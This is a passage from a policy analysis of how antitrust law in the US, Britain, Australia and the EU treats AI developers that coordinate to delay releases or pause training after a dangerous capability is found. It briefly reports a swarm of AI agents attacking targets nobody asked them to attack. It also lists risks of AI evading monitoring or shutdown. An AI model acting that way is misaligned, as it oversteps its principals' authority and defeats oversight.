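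Companies can also influence these orders more easily by lobbying. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2021) records that the government did not formally consult anyone about the order, but did involve the companies that would benefit, to make sure it gave them "sufficient scope". There was good reason to ask these companies, since they knew best what they needed to discuss, but the food producers who would buy the gas had no formal chance to comment. The department admitted that the companies might learn how their competitors operated, but concluded, without preparing an impact assessment, that a shortage would be much worse.

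Parliament did little to fill the gap. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee described the carbon dioxide order in a report but did not draw it to the House's special attention. The Joint Committee did so on 12 January 2022, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021*. By then the price talks had been over for three months, and the order had less than three weeks left.

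Ministers have also used the power outside emergencies, although the law requires "exceptional and compelling" reasons. On 14 October 2021, six days before the carbon dioxide order, a minister signed *The Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* (2021). It let the Premier League renew its British television contracts without a new auction. The league argued that this would give clubs a secure income after the pandemic. That may be true, but televised football is less essential than food or hospital care.

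A sector-wide order also makes it harder to stop a bad agreement. Defending its own system after the pandemic, the ACCC argued that a regulator has established methods for weighing the benefits and harm of a particular plan. Britain's groceries order supports its case. Companies could cooperate for two weeks before telling the minister. If the minister then found a harmful agreement that met all the order's conditions, he would have had to change the law to stop it, normally with another 28 days' notice. The ACCC could revoke an interim authorisation at any time.

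## The AI safety agreements that might need urgent clearance

Most of the companies that used these emergency procedures wanted to supply more of something or to share out what they had. AI developers might instead want permission to hold back a product because it is dangerous. They could face this choice after a dangerous capability discovery, a finding, usually from testing, that an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm and that rival models may soon be able to do too.

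Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into a power grid's control systems with almost no human help. Two competitors are training models of about the same size, which will probably gain the same ability within weeks. The table lists the developer's options, some of which are already legal, starting with the one that carries the least risk under American law.

| Step | Is there an agreement? | What a claimant would allege |
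|---|---|---|
| Warn competitors | No, if each company then decides alone what to do | The warning was an offer to hold back together, and the others accepted |
| Share test methods and results | Yes, to exchange information | The companies learned each other's plans and competed less hard |
| Share a fix | Usually, on the terms for using it | They fixed a price, or kept the fix from smaller competitors |
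| Limit who gets access | Only if they choose the customers together | They divided up customers, or boycotted some |
| Delay a release | Yes, if each waits because the others have promised to | They restricted output |
| Stop training | Yes, if each stops because the others have promised to | They restricted output and stopped competing to improve their models |

### Warnings, tests and fixes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that acts alone cannot break it. Courts do not find an agreement merely because competitors watch one another and behave alike, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. If the two competitors read the warning, repeated the test on their own models and each decided to wait, a claimant would have a weak case. The case would be much stronger if the developer had also offered to hold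 its model back until June provided they did the same.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and shared the results. Anyone could use those models, so the results revealed little about either company's plans. Results from an unreleased model are more sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them how capable the next product will be and perhaps when to expect it. A court would normally judge an exchange of such results under the rule of reason. The developers could reduce their antitrust risk by sharing the test and the dangerous result but nothing about release dates or customers.

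They could also use an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members have had an information-sharing arrangement since March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works.

Sharing a fix is also fairly safe under antitrust law, since it gives customers better products sooner, but the terms of the agreement could still be illegal. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a minimum price so that they can afford to keep doing safety research. A court could treat that as price fixing and refuse to consider the research as a justification.

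### Limits on customers, releases and training

A developer acting alone can restrict a dangerous model to customers it trusts, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. If three developers agreed to sell such models only to electricity companies and security firms, then a customer they refused could sue them for a boycott, which is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. If they agreed that one would serve the electricity companies and another the banks, they would be allocating the market, which courts condemn per se.

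Agreements to delay a release or stop training are the most exposed under competition law because both restrict output, even if the developers stop before they have anything to sell. Stopping training sets products back further than delaying a release, because the developer still has to finish building the model before it can go on sale.

### Coordinated pausing

A developer that stopped alone would fall behind without removing the danger, since its competitors would soon have models with the same ability. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter that asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. None of them could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

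Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way round this problem in a 2023 paper on coordinated pausing. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers receive a notice of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
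4. Researchers investigate the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

In the power grid example, the third step would stop the two competitors even though their models had not yet failed any test. This is useful because they would stop before reaching the dangerous ability, but it is legally risky because one company's test result would reduce other companies' output.

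Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing, but the public pressures them to pause when a dangerous capability is discovered. Each company decides alone, so the antitrust risk is low. But a company has little reason to pause if it doubts its competitors will.

In the second version, the developers sign a contract with one another. They commit to hiring a third party to test their models, telling each other about failures, and pausing. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as an output restriction and condemn it per se.

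In the third version, each developer signs a contract with the same outside auditor rather than with the other developers. It promises to pause if the auditor reports that its model, or anyone else's, has failed. This arrangement is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But each developer would sign because it expects the others to sign, and a claimant would argue that the separate contracts amount to one agreement.

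The fourth version is a law that requires developers to pause. It raises no antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

Developers also have trouble making a pause both effective and legally safe. For a pause to work, they need firm commitments, prompt notices, a way to check that the others have stopped, and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that a claimant could use all of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court but much easier to break.

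OpenAI has made a public promise that could lead to an agreement of this kind. Its charter says that if a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly help the project without the project's consent. Felstead concludes that acting on the promise could raise antitrust issues, depending on the facts. OpenAI has not defined which projects would qualify or how close they would have to be.

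### Could a pause avoid per se condemnation?

Courts do not condemn every output restriction per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against the NCAA's limits on how many college football games could be televised, but it did so under the rule of reason, because competing teams have to agree on rules to have any games to sell.

AI developers could not easily make the same argument, because they can build models without agreeing on anything. A better argument is that judges have no experience of pauses triggered by safety tests, since courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar kinds of arrangement. Felstead thinks the version with an auditor has the best chance of avoiding the per se rule, though he calls the argument only "colourable", meaning plausible enough to make in court.

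### Professional Engineers

Even under the rule of reason, developers would have to persuade the court that safety counts as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association failed to do this.

The association's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so a client could not compare prices from several engineers before choosing one. The association argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and produce dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether this was true, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and the association could not ask a court to make an exception for engineering. The Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Even under the rule of reason, a court does not consider whether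 the public would be better off with less competition.

AI developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. Felstead considers whether a court might nonetheless see frontier AI (the most advanced models) as different in kind. The possible harm is catastrophic and widely spread, and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause triggered by a failed test and monitored by an outsider.

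The last of these differences is weaker than it looks, because people who drive over a badly designed bridge usually haven't hired the engineer either, and the Court knew that when it ruled against the association. The scale of the harm is a better distinction, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people might die.

The developers could also argue that their agreement was narrow. The engineers permanently banned bidding on every project, safe or not, whereas a pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme would apply only to models like the one that failed, and would end when those models were safe. This would help the developers show that they had restricted competition no more than necessary, but only if the court first accepted that safety could justify a restriction at all, which a careful lawyer would not advise them to count on.

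### From the February inquiry to the Senate bill

In February 2026, the Department of Justice and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors. According to Felstead, several organisations used it to ask for protection for joint safety work by AI developers. He wants the guidance to describe when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. The agencies do not appear to have published any guidance by early December.

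By late June, Anthropic had itself raised the possibility of a pause. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. The essay said Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. A credible pause would need, among other things, the participation of several well-funded developers in more than one country and rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides, according to the essay.

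In July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI security risks. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let companies share information and assistance related to these risks, including staff, software and hardware. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI. The bill would therefore cover all six steps in the power grid example, including a joint halt to training.

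The bill covers the risk that an AI system could:

- fall into the hands of a hostile country such as China, or help that country to develop or use AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure or cause its operators to lose control of it
- become much harder for its developer or the government to monitor, control or shut down
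- improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that makes any of these dangers substantially more likely
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a danger or benefits a hostile country.

Before delaying or limiting anything, the companies would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply. The notice would stay secret, and the government could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction.

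The exemption would work as a defence, so if a customer sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Under the bill, other purposes could play only an insubstantial part in their conduct. A developer could lose its protection if it delayed its model for safety but its emails showed that it also wanted time to catch up with a competitor.

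The bill takes its definition of the antitrust laws from a 2015 cybersecurity statute. That definition includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones, so the defence should also work against many state claims.

The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a pause if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the pause was likely to increase the risks overall. The second ground could apply if three careful American developers stopped and a less careful competitor abroad took the lead.

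The bill has two weaknesses. First, it sets no limit on how long a pause can last, so companies could continue one after the danger had passed, although they would find it increasingly hard to prove that safety was their only purpose. Second, its express ban on price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the sharing of information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. The drafters may have thought that extending the ban to those agreements would contradict the permission to make them, since limits on who can use a model can look like a boycott. But they could have banned price fixing in those agreements without creating that contradiction.

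### A request for a waiver

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

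Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He was not asking for a halt. Anthropic would begin by giving evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, whatever its competitors did. The next step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

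He suggested that the government could mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them. Officials would not have to take part, but he wanted them to grant a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover any resulting agreement. The government would also need legislation to do more than promise not to prosecute.

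Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 14 September that he welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but did not want to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

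### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

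The damages could be large even if each customer lost little. If a jury found that the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less each month for a year, ten million subscribers would have lost $120 million between them, and the companies would have to pay triple that, $360 million.

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or minutes. They allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and that the other companies' leaders accepted it by responding favourably. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

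The companies can argue that praising an essay did not commit them to following it. Amodei did not propose a date, a rate of progress or a list of models, and he said coordination still needed government help. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between competitors. But the three developers could have spent those weeks on shared tests or safety standards without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs will need to show what, if anything, the companies promised one another.

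They object to the companies making a private agreement without an exemption from Congress or a government agency. They do not object to the companies asking for an exemption, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could "kill us all" if the companies control safety through self-serving agreements.

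The case also creates a problem for any procedure that depends on companies asking for clearance first. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway. If a court accepts this reasoning, a developer that asks for clearance and then acts before getting an answer could be worse off than one that never asked. A developer might have good reason to ask and then act without waiting after a dangerous capability is discovered.

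The court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case by early December.

### Washington's response

Some senators had already tried to change the law through the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. No such exemption appears to have become law since. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the November midterm elections.

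The officials who would have to approve or enforce an exemption were sceptical. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. President Trump rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a conspiracy. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

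By October, the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a successful company.

### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that is ahead when development pauses will still be ahead when it resumes, and will have sold its existing models in the meantime without competition from better ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not think the industry should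 police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The companies may still be sincere, since a leading company that feared its own next model would ask for much the same thing as one that feared its competitors. Officials could distinguish these motives more easily by looking at the terms of an agreement. A pause that specifies the failed test, ends on a fixed date unless an outsider extends it, and leaves smaller developers free to release safe models would do little to protect an incumbent, whereas a general licence to discuss the pace of progress would be much more useful to it.

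### Is existing law enough?

Other critics think an exemption would be unnecessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September), Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that developers have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One stressed the need for prompt answers to requests for business review letters, but also warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that new technology would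 soon make obsolete. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, because explicit coordination without one might lead to a slippery slope.

Several of these experts assumed that courts would weigh a safety agreement under the rule of reason. That assumption is fair for shared tests and fixes, but much less safe for a joint halt. One expert cited *Professional Engineers* as a possible bar to weighing safety against harm to competition, and added that officials at the antitrust agencies are not qualified to do it. If they did, the expert argued, they would have to justify many other agreements in the same way whenever a social goal became popular.

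Felstead accepts that courts might eventually uphold some safety agreements, but thinks this would do little to reassure a company's chief lawyer. The company might spend years in court before it won, so an unsure lawyer will tell it to wait. Felstead wants a narrow exemption rather than a general one, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

Each side is right about some agreements. Developers can already warn each other, share many test results and pass on a fix, and a company that refuses to do so on antitrust grounds is probably being too cautious. Developers have much better reason to worry about agreeing to hold back models. The September lawsuit supports Felstead's point about deterrence whether or not it succeeds, because the plaintiffs needed only public statements to bring it.

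### Which proposals could work within days?

Only some of these proposals would help in the week after a dangerous capability discovery.

| Proposal | Could developers act within days? | Would it protect them from private claims? |
|---|---|---|
| New agency guidance | Yes, if the guidance already covered their plan | No, though a court might find it persuasive |
| Prompt review letters | Perhaps, if the agencies revived a fast procedure | No |
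| Schiff and Banks's bill | Yes, as soon as they had sent a notice | It would give them a defence, which they would have to prove |
| Narrow waiver | Yes, if the government had issued it in advance | Only if Congress provided for it |
| Common safety standard | Yes, if the standard already covered the danger | No, though a court would probably apply the rule of reason |
| Legal duty to pause | Yes, if the law already set the threshold | Yes, for what the law required |

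The Senate bill would be the quickest of these for an unforeseen danger. The three developers in the power grid example could send their notice on Monday evening and stop training that night, because no official would check their claims first. But a developer that exaggerated a danger could hold up its competitors' models for weeks before the Attorney General found out and obtained an injunction.

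Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution but sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon. Such a duty would also protect the public from a developer that refused to join a voluntary pause. But lawmakers would have to choose the thresholds before knowing exactly what the next dangerous capability would be. For example, a threshold for attacks on power grids would not stop a model that could design a new virus.

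## A dangerous capability discovery taken through each procedure

This section uses an invented case to show how each procedure would deal with companies that want to keep a product off the market because it is dangerous. None of the companies in the past cases wanted to do this.

### The hypothetical case

On a Monday in early December 2026, developer A finishes testing an unreleased model and finds that a person with little training could use it to cause harm on a very large scale. Three rivals, B, C and D, are weeks away from finishing similar models. All four are headquartered in the United States and also sell their models in Europe, Britain and Australia.

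A wants to do four things with its rivals:

1. tell them what it found
2. hold back all their new models for 30 days
3. share a fix once it has one
4. agree on when releases can resume.

Existing models would stay on sale, and the companies could keep training new ones. A needs permission mainly for the second and fourth, because together they restrict output.

### How far each procedure would get

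A could apply to the ACCC for interim authorisation on Monday evening. It would be better to apply alone and name the other three, since the ACCC cannot authorise an agreement the four make before its decision. A hold is easy to reverse, which favours authorisation. If the ACCC took its median pandemic time of two business days, the companies would have authorisation on Wednesday. But most of the pandemic applicants wanted to maintain supplies. 7-Eleven, which wanted to close shops, waited 11 business days. The same wait here would end on the Tuesday of the third week, halfway through the 30 days.

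Australia's 2026 law would require a new declaration, because the current one concerns the conflicts in the Middle East. The Treasurer could probably make one, since the law covers harm that is only likely to arise. A national emergency declaration would also work, and the Parliamentary Library notes that such a declaration can cover an emergency that is likely to occur inside or outside Australia. It is unclear how long either would take. The only exceptional circumstances declaration so far came four weeks after the law.

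A British minister could easily find "exceptional and compelling reasons" for an exclusion order. The groceries order took effect nine days after the government announced it. On that schedule, an order here would take effect on the Wednesday of the second week. The carbon dioxide order took effect more than six weeks after the companies began talking. Both orders covered earlier conduct, so the developers might be able to start cooperating once a minister promised an order.

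The European Commission answers only new questions, and one about a hold triggered by a safety test would probably qualify. But the answer could take months. The Commission took two days in 2020 to review a plan it had requested, and about seven months in 2025 to review one it hadn't requested. In legal scholarship, *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) looks for conflicts between cooperation on AI and EU competition law and suggests ways to reduce them.

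In the United States, all four developers would have to sign a request for a business review letter. The Department of Justice could revive its 2020 procedure and answer within about a week. Otherwise, the wait would probably be about four months, which was the average in the previous decade. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would protect the companies much better, but a federal official would have to start the process. In 2020, that process took more than eight months to produce a plan that companies could use.

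| Procedure | Who acts first | Is the trigger met? | What the companies file | Likely first day of cover | Whom the cover binds | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian interim authorisation | A, by applying | Yes | An application, a public version and reasons for urgency | Wednesday at best, or Tuesday of week 3 | The ACCC, courts and private claimants in Australia | At the final decision, or when the ACCC revokes it |
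| Australia's 2026 law | The Treasurer or the Prime Minister | Arguably, but it needs a new declaration | An application, unless the ACCC makes a class exemption | Unclear, perhaps week 5, with backdating | The same | On a set date, on revocation or when the declaration ends |
| British exclusion order | A minister | Probably | A notice after the agreement, if the order requires one | Wednesday of week 2 at best, with backdating | The regulator, courts and private claimants in Britain | On a set date, or when a minister makes another order |
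| European Commission guidance letter | The developers, by asking | Probably | Full facts and a legal analysis | About 7 months, or days if the Commission wanted the hold | Nobody firmly, though the Commission would not normally fine them | When the Commission withdraws it |
| US business review letter | All four developers, by asking | Yes | The plan, any contracts and market information | About 4 months, or about a week under a revived fast procedure | Nobody; the Department of Justice only states its intentions | When the Department changes its mind, or after a year under the 2020 terms |
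| US voluntary agreement | The President or a delegated official | Arguably | Nothing at first | After more than 8 months | Courts in federal and state cases, if the companies prove their defence | After 5 years, unless officials end or renew it |

Australia is the only country likely to give the developers legal protection in the first week, but they face much greater legal risk in American courts. Judging by past practice, they would have no protection against private claims there until long after the 30 days had ended.

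### Asking a regulator to approve less

The ACCC could approve a hold even though it reduces supply, because Australian law lets it count the prevention of harm as a public benefit. It would then have to compare that benefit with what customers lost.

Suppose that waiting a month for better models costs customers $500 million, and that misuse of the models would do $100 billion of damage. The hold is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that misuse by more than half a percentage point. These figures are invented, but the ACCC would need real estimates of the same quantities. It could make a reasonable guess at the cost to customers from the companies' sales, but it has no experience that would help it estimate a change in the probability of a disaster.

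Under *Professional Engineers*, an American court would probably refuse to weigh the safety benefits of the agreement against its harm to competition. The Department of Justice could still decide not to sue the developers, but its pandemic letters are weak precedent for that decision.

The developers can make approval easier by agreeing only that each may launch once its own model passes the test. They might then launch weeks apart, and they would still compete to finish first. A regulator could also see immediately when the agreement had achieved its purpose. A shared launch date is unnecessary, and it would mean that all four had coordinated their releases, whatever their reasons.

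They could also limit the hold to models that fail the test or are likely to. If D were working on a small model for translating documents, for example, delaying it would make nobody safer.

### What a filing would give away

Most of these procedures make some information public. The ACCC keeps a public register, the Department of Justice publishes each request when it responds, and a federal agency has to announce a meeting about a voluntary agreement a week ahead. This publicity gave mask distributors no reason for concern. But if a notice disclosed that the four leading developers had stopped releasing models because of a dangerous capability, criminals and hostile governments would learn that there was a capability worth finding and roughly who had it. They could try to steal A's model, or look for the same capability in models already on sale.

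The ACCC can leave confidential details out of its register, but the names of the four companies and the word "hold" would still reveal a lot. Australia's 2026 law lets the ACCC keep a whole authorisation off the register until after the crisis, but the declaration that comes first is public. The Treasurer would have to describe the circumstances in it, though "risks from advanced AI systems" might be vague enough. A British order has the same problem.

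The Schiff and Banks bill in the U.S. Senate handles secrecy best. It would give officials no discretion to release the companies' notice or anything that would reveal its substance. However, it does not require publication even after the danger has passed. Customers would never learn why a model had arrived late, so they could not judge whether the companies had a good reason.

It would be better to tell the public within days that four named companies had suspended certain releases for up to 30 days, but keep the test, the result and the fix secret until an outside expert judged them safe to publish. The announcement would still alert some people to the danger, but four companies all missing their expected launch dates would attract attention anyway.

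### Who could vouch for the evidence?

In 2020, health departments and emergency agencies told competition officials how many masks hospitals needed, and often organised the cooperation as well. In this case, a competition official would have only A's word that its model was dangerous, and A's rivals could not check this claim without seeing the model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, is a possible equivalent. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that large technology companies have agreed to let the center assess their models for risks such as misuse and cyberattacks. The center reviews models at an early stage but does not block releases. Britain also has an official testing body, the AI Security Institute, which could advise a minister on an exclusion order.

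Such a body would have to find out whether the model really gives this help, whether the rivals' models are likely to give it too, and whether the fix works. The first might take a day or two, if A handed over the model and the test. The others would take longer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company worked with the US and British governments and others for thousands of hours over several weeks to test the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before launching it in 2026. A regulator would have to approve the start of the hold on a partial answer, and ask for a fuller one before extending it.

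Experts can also disagree about how much danger is acceptable. In June 2026, US officials made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and another model because of a reported way around their safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), government and industry had not agreed on how severe such a weakness must be to raise an alarm. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a standard scale might have prevented the order. A competition authority would need the same kind of scale, because applicants could otherwise define "severe" however they wanted.

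The testing body should not also decide the competition question. It could confirm that a 30-day hold is reasonable on safety grounds and still miss a clause that lets the four companies share customer lists, which a competition official would be likely to notice.

### One approval, many courts

If the ACCC granted interim authorisation on Wednesday, the developers could safely hold back their models in Australia. But this would achieve very little if they released the models in the United States, since anyone could use the American version. The hold has to be worldwide to work, and a worldwide hold affects American customers, who can sue in an American court for triple damages. The Australian authorisation would not be a defence there.

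It might even hurt them, because a public application would give claimants much more detailed evidence of an agreement than the public statements behind the September lawsuit did.

The developers therefore need American legal protection first, and should treat approvals elsewhere as additions. This is awkward because the United States has the slowest strong procedure of the six. Regulators, who already talk to one another about mergers, could help by agreeing in advance to accept the same technical certificate, so that A would not have to prove the danger four times. But even if the approvals were perfectly coordinated, each country's courts would still apply their own law.

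Approval also covers only the developers who ask for it. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that foreign models trail American ones by only four to six months, according to Just Security. A 30-day hold would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that lead if foreign developers kept working at the same speed. The loss might be smaller, because some foreign developers make progress by copying American models through their public services, and they cannot copy an unreleased model. But that works only if all the leading American companies hold back, because access to any one of their models could be enough for a copier.

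### An emergency with no clear end

The pandemic permissions ended when shops had food again and hospitals had masks. A dangerous capability discovery has no clear end point like this. Once A's model has shown that a capability is possible, other developers will reach it sooner or later, and the next model may be more dangerous.

Existing powers guard poorly against the risk that a temporary hold slowly turns into a permanent arrangement among four competitors about when to release products. An Australian Treasurer can keep extending a declaration, and the Schiff and Banks bill sets no limit.

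Holding back the private models would protect people from cyberattacks for only a limited time. According to Just Security, Britain's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best private ones on cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, the public could download something about as dangerous as A's model by the following summer, and holding back the private models would no longer protect many people. The delay is useful for repairing vulnerable systems, so the developers would need to show that somebody was using the time to repair them.

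A fixed time limit would work better than a promise to stop when the danger is over. The hold could end automatically after 30 days unless the testing body found that the fix had failed. A second period could require a full review of benefit and harm, which the regulator would have had time to do by then, and customers and smaller developers could comment.

### Approving the agreement before anyone needs it

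Officials and companies could do most of the slow work before anyone discovers a dangerous capability. Britain's fuel plan and America's sealift agreements already work this way.

An agreement among AI developers would have to settle in advance which test results count, who confirms them, what each company must hold back, and for how long. Under such an agreement, A would report its result on Monday afternoon. The testing body would repeat the test, perhaps by Wednesday, and the hold would then begin without a new decision about competition law. B, C and D would have promised months earlier to take part, before any of them knew who would have the most to lose.

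This approach depends on describing a danger that nobody has seen yet. A list of specific capabilities would soon be out of date. The agreement could instead refer to how much help a model gives and how much harm could follow, whatever the subject, but this again requires an agreed scale. One of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that a standard-setting organisation might handle safety concerns under existing law. Writing the scale there would at least be legally safer because, as Felstead explains, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards.

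The nuclear fuel agreement took eight months from announcement to approval, so an AI agreement that officials began preparing in January 2027 might not be ready until September. The government would have to start the process, and it has so far treated the companies' requests for protection with suspicion. The developers could apply for an ordinary authorisation in Australia themselves without waiting for an emergency, but it would protect them only in Australia.

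### Faster cover for an unforeseen danger

If no existing agreement fits, automatic cover on notification is the quickest alternative. The Schiff and Banks bill would provide it but would never require anyone to check the companies' evidence. Congress could keep the speed and reduce the risk by making the cover expire after, say, 14 days unless the testing body had confirmed the result.

Under the 1993 statute, companies in a joint research venture can get a weaker form of protection by notifying the Department of Justice and the FTC. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and successful claimants can recover only their actual losses. A and its rivals might be able to use this protection to develop tests and a fix together. Just Security doubts that it will often suit AI research, because the protection involves formal contracts, which researchers in a hurry rarely have.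 It would not cover the hold, since the statute excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product.

Felstead proposes a narrow exception to that exclusion for safety pauses, provided the companies agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The exception would give less protection than the Senate bill, because customers could still sue and win. But the developers could argue that their hold was reasonable, and they would not face triple damages if they lost. Members of Congress who dislike exemptions might find that easier to accept.

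Retrospective cover is much less useful by itself. If Australia or Britain backdated its approval to Monday, it would protect whatever the four companies had already done. But on Monday they would not know whether approval was coming, and a cautious lawyer would tell them to wait for it. Some companies would go ahead and others would not, which defeats the purpose of a joint hold. Backdating is most useful for covering the first few hours or days after a discovery, when the companies have sent a notice but the authorities are still reading it.

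All of these remedies would work better with sealed filings, because A might otherwise delay its notice while its lawyers argued over what to leave out.

### Would this shelter collusion?

Critics of an exemption have a strong case. Any fast procedure makes abuse easier because it checks less.

In the hypothetical, A has a finished model and its rivals are weeks behind. A's warning is fairly believable, because after a 30-day hold all four might launch at about the same time and A would lose most of its lead. B, C and D have much more reason to exaggerate, because they would gain from agreeing that A's model was too dangerous to release. A company in last place could also report an alarming result from its own unfinished model to try to stop everyone ahead of it.

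An outside test would deal with most of this, since it would expose both kinds of exaggeration. It would not stop all four companies from prolonging the hold because it suits them. They could keep selling their existing models without new competition, and there will always be another worrying test result to justify an extension. A cap on the total days of hold per year would help. So would letting smaller developers release models that pass the test, because the four companies would gain less from a hold that didn't protect them from new competitors.

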